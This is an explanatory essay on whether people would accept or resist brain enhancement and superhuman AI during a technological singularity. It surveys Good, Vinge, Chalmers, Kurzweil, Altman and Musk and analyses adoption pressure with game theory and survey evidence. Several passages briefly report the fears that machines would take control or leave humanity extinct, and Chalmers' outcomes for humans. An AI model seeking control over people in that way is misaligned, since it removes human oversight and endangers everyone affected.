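# Would humans embrace or resist a technological singularity, and what would follow?

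## What there is to accept or refuse

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence, in machines or enhanced people, drives very rapid change. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s without agreeing on one meaning. Their disagreement matters to the question of whether people would welcome or fight such a period, because in some accounts ordinary people rebuild their own brains, while in others they can do little but watch.

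### Three accounts of the singularity

In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician and Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague, suggested how this might happen in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He reasoned that people could set a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would follow, and nobody would need to work any more.

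Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which they usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

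In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good left implicit. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. The best machine it can design is more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

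Chalmers also sets out the argument as three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He takes "soon" to mean within decades, and allows centuries for the first premise. The argument assumes that systems can be compared by how intelligent they are, which Chalmers admits someone might deny. Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters", which is the only place human attitudes enter the argument. A defeater is anything, such as disaster, disinclination or active prevention, that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones.

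The word "singularity" fits best when the machines become faster as well as more intelligent. If the first design cycle takes two years and each cycle doubles the designers' speed, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many cycles would fit inside four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physics rules out infinitely many cycles, as Chalmers says, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits on thought.

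Good had mixed feelings about all this, and they changed with age. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote the paper's famous passage usually leave out that sentence. They also tend to drop the proviso that the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's former assistant showed Barrat a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

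The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its name and opened up the ways of reaching it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
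- links between computers and people so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the awake computers leave people out altogether. Vinge called the human-centred approach intelligence amplification, and he set a low threshold for it. He guessed that even in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He thought amplification would probably be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped it would be safer, but he was disappointed. One of his informal reviewers warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge noted that humans carry the effects of millions of years of deadly competition, which a mind built from nothing might lack.

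The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats the human route as the main one. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. That definition does not mention merging, but the chapter soon adds that the singularity will be the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which no distinction between human and machine will remain. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil includes the merger in the definition. He defines the singularity as the event, which he expects around 2045, in which people expand their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud".

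If everyone refused implants, Good's intelligence explosion would be unaffected, because it requires only one sufficiently capable machine. Vinge's awake computers could also still arrive. Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines could not happen, but the machines of human-level intelligence he forecast for the end of the 2020s could still be built. A general refusal to merge would therefore determine who takes part in a singularity, but might not affect whether one happens.

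### Two choices

"Embracing the singularity" can mean a personal choice to take an enhancement or a public choice to let others build superhuman AI (AI that does better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). A person can accept one and refuse the other without contradiction.

Kurzweil describes one such person, perhaps unintentionally. His 2005 chapter ends with an imaginary conversation between Molly, a woman living in 2004, and George, a machine intelligence from 2048. Molly asks what will happen if she wants to stay as she is. George promises to be devoted to her either way, but offers to be more than her "transcendent servant". Molly answers that a transcendent servant doesn't sound so bad. She is inclined to refuse the enhancement and keep the superhuman machine, though she then worries about becoming a revered pet.

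In the reverse case, an air traffic controller might gladly have an implant that let her hold forty aircraft in mind instead of fifteen, but also want her government to forbid any company to build superhuman AI. Her views are consistent because she would still make the decisions and answer for them with the implant, whereas a superhuman machine might take decisions away from everyone, and she has seen no evidence that its makers could control it.

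The two choices also differ in who gets to make them. Molly can refuse an implant by herself, as long as no one penalises her for it, but if even one company builds superhuman AI, the controller will live with the results whether or not she objected. Her refusal can change the outcome only if enough other people share it and some institution acts on it. Personal enhancement affects bystanders too, as the warning to Vinge about an elite suggests, but those effects depend on how many people take it and how much it does for them. Because the two choices differ in this way, evidence about what people would put in their own heads is weak evidence about what they would allow an AI company to build, and vice versa.

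### From a therapeutic implant to an uploaded mind

The personal choice covers a range of very different procedures. The range starts with therapy, which restores an ability that illness or injury has taken away. Implants already do this. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and deep brain stimulators reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Brain-computer interfaces, which record from or stimulate the brain and link it to a computer, have let a small number of paralysed people move a cursor, type or speak through a synthesiser, mostly as volunteers in trials.

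An enhancing implant would raise a healthy person's abilities above where they started. No currently available implant does this for memory or reasoning. Much of the hardware might be the same as in therapy, but whether the benefit justifies brain surgery depends on the patient. Steering a cursor by thought greatly helps a man who cannot move his hands, but adds little for someone who can already use a mouse.

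There is also an engineering gap, which Vinge described in 1993. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that because people learn so flexibly, surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons precisely. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but it would require a detailed map of how vision works and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new high-bandwidth pathway to those the brain already has would be far harder still. He wrote that putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not be enough, and suggested that researchers try growing the connection along with the brain in animal embryos. Electrodes have improved since then, but a therapeutic device can often use a pathway the brain already has, while an enhancement of thought would probably need a new one.

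Merging means joining a brain to AI so closely that the machine does part of the person's thinking, which goes far beyond controlling a computer by thought. No such merging exists. Someone who consults a chatbot all day has not merged with it, because everything still passes through her eyes and fingers at the pace of reading and typing. In 2005 Kurzweil expected billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to make the connection. He thought the machine part would come to dominate because biological intelligence stays roughly fixed, while the machine part at least doubles in power every year. If the machine part began at a thousandth of the biological part, it would equal it in about ten years and be a thousand times larger in twenty. The calculation assumes this yearly doubling. It also assumes that computing power would become the person's own thought, which nobody has shown.

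The most extreme option is uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer. Nobody has done this to a human. Chalmers describes three ways it might work. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would copy the brain and leave it intact, perhaps with a scanner fine enough to record individual synapses, though in 2010 Chalmers foresaw no such scanner in the near future.

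Choosing whether to upload may mean choosing whether to stay alive. Chalmers asks both whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. Philosophers who tie consciousness to biology say that no upload could be conscious. Chalmers leans the other way. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with perfect substitutes, so that behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish at a single replacement, fade while the person keeps insisting that nothing has changed, or stay. He finds the first extremely unlikely and the second implausible, so he concludes that it stays. Even if he is right, a conscious upload might be a new person with the old one's memories, in which case someone who agreed to destructive uploading would have agreed to die. An implant for Parkinson's disease raises no question that serious, so a patient's consent to one is little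 evidence of whether she would agree to be uploaded.

### Where humans might end up

Chalmers sees four options for humans in a world that already contains AI more intelligent than any of them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people live with little or no contact with the superhuman systems, perhaps because one side or the other lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, people share a world with these systems and are inferior to them. Under integration, people become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading first and enhancing afterwards.

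On grounds of self-interest, he prefers integration. He sees isolation as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that many would dislike. Inferiority may prove unworkable because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and it could make human lives less significant, though he grants that it might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. But integration would probably require people to give up their biological core entirely to keep up with nonbiological systems in the long run, which brings back the doubts about survival.

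The list treats humanity as one party, but some people could accept enhancement while others refuse it. In Kurzweil's account, superhuman intelligences would appear to those who decline as devoted servants, and would spend only a trivial part of their powers serving them. The best outcome Vinge could hope for included benign treatment for those who "remained unaltered", and perhaps even the appearance of being masters. Both describe a comfortable form of Chalmers's inferiority for some people, alongside integration for others. That comfort would depend on what the machines, or the enhanced people, valued. Chalmers warns that if a superhuman system cares about scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, people cannot expect to survive in the long run. People who refuse enhancement in such a world give up integration and have no say in which of the other three outcomes they get.

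All four options also assume that somebody has built the superhuman AI. If the air traffic controller's campaign succeeded, no such system would exist. Chalmers doesn't list that outcome because he is asking what happens after one is built.

Writers on the subject hold five main views about what people will or should do. Some expect people to accept merging with machines one step at a time, while others expect competition to leave them little choice. A third group argues that people should refuse to merge, a fourth that supporters and opponents would not tolerate each other, and a fifth that machines will advance too fast for any merger to keep up. They disagree about whether people want brain enhancement at all, whether public opposition can stop or slow superhuman AI, and how acceptance or refusal would change the risks.

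## The view that people will accept merging one step at a time

Kurzweil expects most people to merge with AI without deciding to. He thinks they will accept a series of useful devices, each only a little stranger than the last, until machines do most of their thinking. He has held this view since at least 1999, though his dates have moved. In *The Web Within Us* (1999), he predicted that in the 2020s neural implants would no longer be only for people with disabilities. His forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published the same year, went further. According to The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, he predicted that most people would have implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity. In his 2024 book, he expects that within about a decade simple brain-computer interfaces will affect daily life much as smartphones do. He expects the neocortex,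 the outer layer of the brain that handles language and reasoning, to be linked to the cloud in the 2030s.

The 1999 forecast has three years left to run and looks very unlikely to come true. That counts against Kurzweil's timetable, but it says less about his account of why people would accept the devices if someone built them. He never sets that account out as a formal argument. His books and interviews support the following reconstruction:

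1. Each step towards merging is small, and useful to the person who takes it.
2. Patients receive the first implants, which makes the devices familiar to everyone else.
3. Prices fall until almost anyone can afford a device that works well.
4. People who reject the idea of a device accept the device itself once it is on sale and others are using it.
5. So nobody faces a single moment at which they must choose whether to merge.

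The argument is about what people will put in their own heads. Kurzweil makes a separate claim about whether the public could stop the technology, comparing ethical debates to stones in a stream.

### How small the step is

Kurzweil treats the implant as the next in a long line of tools. In a 2017 interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he starts with the stick that let someone reach fruit on a higher branch. He says phones are already "brain extenders", and that whether such a device sits inside or outside the body is "an arbitrary distinction". A phone already multiplies its power by connecting to millions of computers in the cloud. People now use those computers through a screen, and he expects their brains to connect to them directly in the 2030s.

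He is right that people already rely on phones to remember numbers and find their way. If all that matters is where the information comes from, the skull is not an important boundary. But it matters a good deal for other reasons. Putting a device inside it requires surgery, which can cause bleeding or infection. People can try a phone for a week without risking their health, and they can easily put it away or replace it when a better one comes out.

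If a phone is already a brain extender, as Kurzweil argues, its owner has most of the benefit and less reason to have surgery for the rest. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he describes what is left to gain: phones are "a little slow", and people would like thoughts to appear without having to type. Not having to type would be convenient, but it is hard to see many healthy people having brain surgery for it.

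Kurzweil does expect the eventual benefits to go far beyond convenience. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said that our ancestors gained extra neocortex about two million years ago, and that this made language, music and humour possible. He expects more neocortex in the cloud to bring equally profound forms of communication, which we can no more imagine now than an animal can imagine music. A benefit that large might well justify an operation, but then the step would no longer be small, and people would have to take the benefit on trust. Kurzweil could reply that the first implants will offer modest improvements and later ones will build on them. But the first implant would require a healthy person to accept surgery for the first time, while offering the least benefit.

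Kurzweil proposes to avoid the surgery by having microscopic robots place the electrodes from inside the bloodstream, which he calls noninvasive. Sam Kean, who reviewed the 2024 book in *We Are the Borg* for The American Scholar, disagrees with that description and doubts that people will have overcome their squeamishness by the late 2030s. Kean may be too skeptical about squeamishness, since most people accept injections, and a safe injection would remove the biggest practical difference between an implant and a phone. But nobody has built such robots, so Kurzweil's prediction about what people will accept depends on his prediction about engineering.

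### From patients to healthy buyers

The medical part of the case has the best evidence because the first steps have already happened. In 1999 Kurzweil could point to implants that counteract the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and to a paralysed stroke patient who communicated through a computer after researchers at Emory University placed an electrode in his brain. When asked in Qualcomm's *The Man-Machine Merger* (2012) for evidence that people were merging with machines, he again began with Parkinson's patients, who "suddenly come alive" when their implants relieve their rigidity. He then moved straight from patients to everyone else, saying "We're all handicapped in what we can remember".

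That sentence makes enhancement sound like therapy by changing the standard of comparison. A Parkinson's patient is handicapped compared with other people and with her own past, while a healthy person who forgets names is handicapped only compared with a machine or with someone he might become. He may still want a better memory, but he has less reason than the patient to risk an operation.

Therapy can nevertheless lead to elective use. Surgeons developed much of modern plastic surgery to repair the faces of soldiers wounded in the First World War, and healthy people now pay for it in large numbers. Deep brain stimulation, however, has not so far become something healthy people buy. The French neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid, whom Kurzweil credits with the Parkinson's treatment, began this work in the late 1980s. Since then the operation has become safer and better known, and doctors have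 extended it to other illnesses, including severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. One reason healthy people do not buy it is that nobody has shown it would make them think better, so the case tells us little about what they would do if it did.

### What gets cheaper

Kurzweil's claim about prices is also a reply to the worry that only the rich will have implants. In *Response to Critics*, a chapter of his 2005 book, he says a new information technology goes through four stages. At first it works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a bit better and is merely expensive, later it works quite well and is inexpensive, and finally it works extremely well and is almost free. He thought that going from expensive early adoption to ubiquity took about ten years in 2005, and would take only two or three by 2025.

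The price of computing has fallen enormously, though more slowly than Kurzweil sometimes says. At the Council on Foreign Relations he put the fall at 50 per cent a year, which over nineteen years would multiply the computing a dollar buys by about 520,000. In his 2024 book he gives the actual increase since 2005 as about 11,200 times, a doubling about every seventeen months.

An implant, however, is only partly a computer. Suppose the electronics cost $10,000 and the operation and hospital care cost $30,000. If the price of the electronics halves every year, they will cost about $310 after five years, but the total will have fallen by only about a quarter, to just over $30,000. Cochlear implants have been sold in the United States since the 1980s, and with surgery they still cost tens of thousands of dollars. Kean makes a similar point ("There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes") about other industries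 that Kurzweil expects to turn into information technology.

Kurzweil would answer that medicine is becoming an information technology too. His example is AIDS drugs, which first cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year and by 2005 were approaching a hundred dollars in poor countries. Prices did fall, but largely because Indian manufacturers sold generic copies, and cheaper computing had little to do with it. Low prices also would not persuade people who refuse for other reasons, such as not wanting a machine in their brain.

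### Saying no to the idea and yes to the product

The argument's psychological appeal comes mostly from a comparison with phones. When the presenter of Science Friday asked whether people would one day have a brain-to-cloud interface and not think twice about it, Kurzweil agreed. He said people tell him they wouldn't do that, but twenty years ago they didn't think they would use phones either, "and now everybody has a phone". He added that when he asks audiences who has a phone with them, everybody raises a hand.

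The raised hands show that people use phones, but not that the same people once refused to. Kurzweil says that very few people had phones in 2005, but his own book that year placed the mobile phone between the "inexpensive" and "almost free" stages and described its widespread use in rural China. Presumably he means smartphones. Hardly anyone could buy a modern smartphone in 2005, so not owning one did not mean refusing it. To support the comparison, he would need examples of people who said they would never carry a smartphone and later did.

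In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a better example for him, because the objections are on record. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council declined to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing the technique, partly because of ethical doubts. The American bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Kurzweil quotes as an opponent of radical life extension, argued against IVF the same year. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and there have been more than ten million since. The procedure is now routine in many countries. But even here, some of the change came from couples who had never objected and wanted a child badly enough to ignore those who did.

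Genetically modified food, by contrast, met lasting resistance in Europe. Kurzweil noted in *Response to Critics* that most crops in the United States were already genetically modified and that "even Europe" was beginning to approve such foods. The European Union did go on to authorise many modified crops for import, largely as animal feed, but twenty years later its farmers were still growing only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In 2015 the Union let member states ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did so for all or part of it. Many supermarkets had already removed modified ingredients from their own brands because customers disliked them.

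The two cases differ in what the user stood to gain. In vitro fertilisation offered infertile couples something they wanted very much and often could not get any other way. European shoppers were offered a modified tomato or biscuit no better than the one on the next shelf, so they lost nothing by refusing it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that acceptance of implants may depend on what the user gains. An implant that restores a paralysed person's speech resembles in vitro fertilisation, while an implant for a healthy person with a phone resembles the modified biscuit until it can do something she values that the phone cannot.

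Kurzweil's argument shows that a survey in which most people turn down a brain implant is weak evidence that they will still turn it down in twenty years, because people are poor at predicting how they will respond to a product they have never seen. It doesn't show that they will accept the implant. To show that, he would have to establish that most technologies people dislike in advance end up in general use, and he draws his examples only from the ones that did.

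### Stones in a stream

A government can forbid a device even if many individuals would happily buy it. In *Response to Critics*, Kurzweil quotes Leon Fuerth, Al Gore's former national security adviser, who told a conference in 2002 that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into a "cyberspace paradise". Kurzweil replies that the technology will not belong to an elite for long, and that people with enhanced intelligence will win the debate because they will be far better debaters. The second reply assumes that some people will already have the enhancement when the debate takes place, and it overlooks that the better debaters may still be a minority of the voters.

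His main reply is that regulation has had no measurable effect on the trends he describes, and that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop them. He compares controversies to stones in a stream, with progress flowing around them. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a web page that reprints part of the chapter, attributes a stronger claim to him, that no such debate has held these technologies up "for one week". The page dates this claim to January 2020 but does not give the occasion.

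Kurzweil's own example is stem-cell research. When he wrote, the United States government was restricting its funding for research on embryonic stem cells. He argued that the controversy had only accelerated other ways to the same goal, such as turning skin cells directly into other kinds of cell. Embryonic research also had other funding, including a three-billion-dollar bond issue in California and a major new centre at Harvard.

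Later events supported much of this. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and by the end of 2007 his team and an American one had done the same with human cells. But the federal limits, which President Bush announced in 2001 and President Obama lifted in 2009, kept American researchers from using federal money to study new embryonic cell lines. Yamanaka's method also drew on what scientists had learned from embryonic cells, so the alternative depended partly on the kind of research that the restrictions hindered. The stream image fits cell research as a whole over a decade, but not the work that the restrictions covered, and the claim about a single week is false for that work.

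Kurzweil's own statements are also hard to reconcile with the stronger version. In the 2005 chapter he warns that unnecessary restrictions, "although temporary", can add to the suffering of millions, which implies that restrictions can delay technology. At the Council on Foreign Relations he praised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering, and said that such guidelines had since been incorporated into law. Before the conference, researchers had suspended some experiments for months. On Science Friday he said that the wish to avoid accidents has helped delay self-driving cars. These were mostly arguments about safety, which the public may well raise about brain implants too.

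Water flows around a stone because there is another way down, but a way around people's objections may not lead to merging. Cell researchers could use skin instead of embryos because both might lead to the same treatments. If people refuse brain implants, however, the easiest alternative is a better AI system on a screen or in an earpiece. Computing would go on improving, as Kurzweil expects, but people wouldn't merge with it.

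### Whether anyone ever has to choose

People can change a great deal through a series of small steps without noticing. They stopped memorising phone numbers, for example, without ever deciding to. They are less likely to accept implants this way, because a surgeon has to ask for consent before operating. Regulators also generally approve a medical device for particular uses, so approval to treat paralysis would not cover selling implants to office workers to improve their memory.

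Gradual acceptance is more plausible after the first operation. Someone who already has an implant for an illness might receive new functions through software updates, each a small addition to a device she has stopped thinking about. Over ten years the machine could take over much of her thinking, and she might never be able to say when she agreed to it. Kurzweil's account would fit her well, but whether it fits healthy people depends on how many of them have the first operation.

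Unlike gradual merging, uploading would require a clear choice. In a passage from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* quoted in the United Church of God's *There Were Cyborgs on the Earth in Those Days*, Kurzweil predicts nostalgia for "our humble carbon-based roots" and compares it to nostalgia for vinyl records. People who miss vinyl can go back to it, as many have, but nobody could go back after a procedure that destroyed their brain in order to copy it.

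Kurzweil's argument does not require everyone to agree. In *Response to Critics* he observes that some people still want to live as people did in the seventh century, and that this does not stop early adopters from setting new customs for the rest. In his 1999 book, as quoted in The Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*, he predicts that by the end of this century, people without implants will be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them. If so, many might accept an implant they did not want in order to avoid being excluded.

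## The view that competition will leave people little choice

Kurzweil expects exclusion to affect only the people who hold out after most others have accepted. Other writers think fear of exclusion would be a major reason people accept implants from the beginning. A person might dislike implants, wish nobody had invented them and still get one, because she would otherwise lose clients or promotions to people who have them. This argument doesn't require anyone to like the device, so surveys in which most people turn down an implant don't refute it. In fact, most Americans expect that people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became common.

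### How two people can both end up worse off

A positional advantage is a benefit that comes from being ahead of others, so it disappears when they catch up. If one of ten candidates for a promotion has a better memory, she may get the job because of it. If all ten improve their memories equally, there is still only one promotion, and each candidate's chance is the same as before.

A small game with made-up scores shows why people might pursue such an advantage anyway. Two lawyers, Ana and Ben, compete for the same clients, and each can get an implant that improves memory. Without implants, they score 3 each. An implant lowers its owner's score by 1, to account for the price, the operation and the risk. A lawyer with the only implant takes clients from the other, gaining 2 while the other loses 2. So if only Ana has an implant, she scores 4 (3 + 2 − 1) and Ben scores 1 (3 − 2). If both have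 one, neither takes clients from the other, and they score 2 each (3 − 1).

| Ana's score, then Ben's | Ben declines | Ben enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana declines** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana enhances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ana does better with an implant whatever Ben does. If he declines, she scores 4 with an implant and 3 without. If he enhances, she scores 2 with an implant and 1 without. The same is true for Ben, so they both have the operation and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had declined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

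Two competing lawyers would both benefit from a promise not to get brain implants, but each would gain by breaking it, and neither could easily check whether the other had. Both would therefore have reason to support a ban. A lawyer with an implant might sincerely vote to outlaw implants, and sales figures would not show how many owners were glad to have one.

Competition does not always lead people to enhance, however. Suppose Ana hates the idea of a machine in her brain so much that enhancing lowers her score by another 1.5. She would then score 2.5 by enhancing if Ben declines and 0.5 if he enhances, so she does better by refusing in both cases. She is still worse off than before implants existed, because Ben will get one and her score will fall from 3 to 1.

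### How far adoption could spread

In the game, an implant improves Ana's score by 1 whether or not Ben has one, so the pressure on her doesn't grow as other people get implants. In a whole profession, though, the pressure might grow. Once most lawyers could hold a thousand pages in mind, courts might shorten deadlines, and a lawyer who had managed well enough without an implant would no longer keep up.

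The American sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in his model has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she will. He imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One will riot whatever the others do, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually everybody riots. But if someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, only one person riots.

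The same reasoning applies to implants. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a population divides as follows:

- 20% get an implant as soon as they can;
- 40% get one once 20% of the population have one;
- 25% get one once 60% have one;
- 15% never do.

The first group brings adoption to 20%, which is enough for the second group to get implants too. That raises adoption to 60%, and the third group follows. Adoption stops at 85%, although only 20% of people wanted an implant regardless of what others did.

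If the 40% wait until a quarter of the population have implants, adoption stops at 20%, because nobody else's threshold has been met. The two populations might give almost the same answers in an opinion survey, yet one would have more than four times as many implants. The lower figure could also be unstable. If an employer paid for implants for an eighth of the waiting group, or 5% of the population, adoption would reach 25%. The remaining 35% would follow, then the next 25%, and the total would again be 85%. A company selling implants would therefore have a reason to make the first ones cheap.

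The example assumes that everyone watches the whole population. A surgeon is more likely to watch other surgeons, and a farmer may not care what surgeons do. Implants could therefore become nearly universal in a few occupations and stay rare elsewhere. The example also assumes that thresholds stay fixed, but news of a few deaths during implant surgery could raise everyone's.

### Rival colleagues and rival species

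Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, comes closest to the argument in the game. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he writes that "those who merge are likely to outcompete those who do not", perhaps "comically so". He hopes people will be able to opt out for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but doubts that markets alone can make this possible. Although he is otherwise deeply skeptical of regulating the merge, he thinks protecting people who decline will probably require some kind of government intervention.

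Ball mostly has in mind devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that read brain signals. Some of these would fall well short of merging, but they would have fewer drawbacks for Ana to weigh, so competition could more easily persuade her to use one.

The technology entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix gave a version of this argument closer to Granovetter's at the TED conference in 2026. According to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), he told the audience that "someone you work with will get it first", that they would hold out for a while as they had with smartphones, and that they would eventually give in. He asked them to imagine a colleague with an implant, which is more persuasive than a national average. But his comparison with smartphones has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because an implant, unlike a phone, requires surgery.

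Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, bases his argument on a different rivalry, between humans and AI. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, he wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. He therefore calls merging "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he expects humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He says the process "probably cannot be stopped", because any scientific advance that physics allows eventually happens.

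Altman's argument gives humanity as a whole a reason to merge, but not each person. If merging kept the peace between people and machines, Ana would enjoy that peace whether or not she had an implant herself. In the game, she suffers directly for declining. Altman's claim that the process cannot be stopped doesn't give her a reason either, because superhuman AI could arrive without her ever agreeing to an operation. He also defines merging very broadly. He says it could mean putting electrodes in our brains, or all becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and someone could do the second while refusing the first.

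Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, worries about much the same rivalry. He told Axios, in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, that humans had pushed other primates into small corners of the world and that machines might do the same to us. He wanted Neuralink to spread intelligence widely so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize digital intelligence. People might feel forced to merge with machines even if doing so would not make them safer.

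Musk also makes a more specific argument about speed. In a 2024 interview, published in Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that a person communicates less than one bit a second, averaged over a day. He said that an AI able to communicate at terabits a second would get bored waiting for us, and that it would be "like talking to a tree". He argued that a faster connection would let people keep up. His average is rough, since it includes sleep and counts each word or fragment of a word as one bit, but a better estimate would not close the gap he describes.

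A faster connection may not help much, however, if the brain is slow. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits a second, even though the senses take in around a billion. They compared tasks such as typing, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube, and found similar rates. On their account, Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the speed he could manage by telephone. Musk could reply that a machine doing part of the thinking would raise the limit, but that would be a much bigger advance than a faster connection, and nobody has shown how to achieve it.

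The philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the idea that humans must join with AI for the species to survive. She called that logic "very twisted" in an article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted, and said developers should build AI in a way that protects privacy and helps people flourish.

Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to work on the problem. Merge Labs says on its hiring page that it wants to connect biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". It plans to do this with interfaces that connect to neurons using molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the first funding round, and said Altman was a co-founder in a personal capacity. None of this mentions falling behind. The company presents its device as something people will want, which is good marketing even if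 competition turns out to be what sells it. One of its scientific founders, Mikhail Shapiro, told Core Memory, in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*, that they were designing something they would want to use themselves.

### Students, pilots and athletes

No company sells an implant that makes healthy people think better, so the evidence about pressure comes from drugs. Sean McCabe and colleagues, in *Non-medical use of prescription stimulants among US college students* (2005), analysed a 2001 survey of 10,904 students at 119 American colleges. About 4% had taken a stimulant such as Ritalin or Adderall without a prescription in the previous year. The share ranged from none at some colleges to 25% at others, and was higher at colleges with more competitive admissions. This is consistent with competition increasing use, but the survey couldn't show that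 competition was the cause. Users also tended to have lower grades, and members of fraternities and sororities were more likely to use the drugs, so social life may explain part of the pattern. Later surveys have often found higher rates, though most students still don't take stimulants without a prescription.

An experiment can separate these explanations better. In *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Sebastian Sattler and colleagues asked students at four German universities how willing they would be to take a drug that improved academic performance in imaginary situations whose details varied. Most were unwilling and thought taking it was morally wrong. But their willingness depended partly on what other students were doing, and fell when the university had rules against the drug or the side effects were serious.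 These answers support the idea that people respond to one another's choices, although the study measured willingness to take an imaginary drug rather than actual drug use.

Soldiers face stronger pressure because their superiors can give them orders. After the 1991 Gulf War, David Emonson and Rodger Vanderbeek surveyed US Air Force pilots about the amphetamines that flight surgeons had issued to keep them awake (*The Use of Amphetamines in U.S. Air Force Tactical Operations during Desert Shield and Storm*, 1995). Of the 464 who replied, 57% had taken the drug at least once, but the figure ranged from 3% to 96% across units. Units flying long patrols used it most, so the missions explain some of the difference. Fewer than half of the pilots surveyed replied, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

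The Air Force described the drug as voluntary, but a consent form it used a decade later let a commander declare a pilot who declined it unfit for a particular mission. A pilot who refused might therefore lose the mission even if no rival had outperformed them, and an employer could put the same kind of pressure on someone who didn't want an implant. The drug also had a benefit that didn't depend on outperforming others, because a pilot who stays awake is less likely to crash.

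Elite sport is the closest of the three to the game, since only one athlete can win. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), surveyed 2,167 athletes at two competitions in 2011. A birthday unknown to the researchers determined whether each athlete answered a question about doping or a harmless one, so a "yes" incriminated nobody. After subtracting the "yes" answers they expected to the harmless question, the researchers estimated that 44% of athletes at the World Championships and 57% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year.

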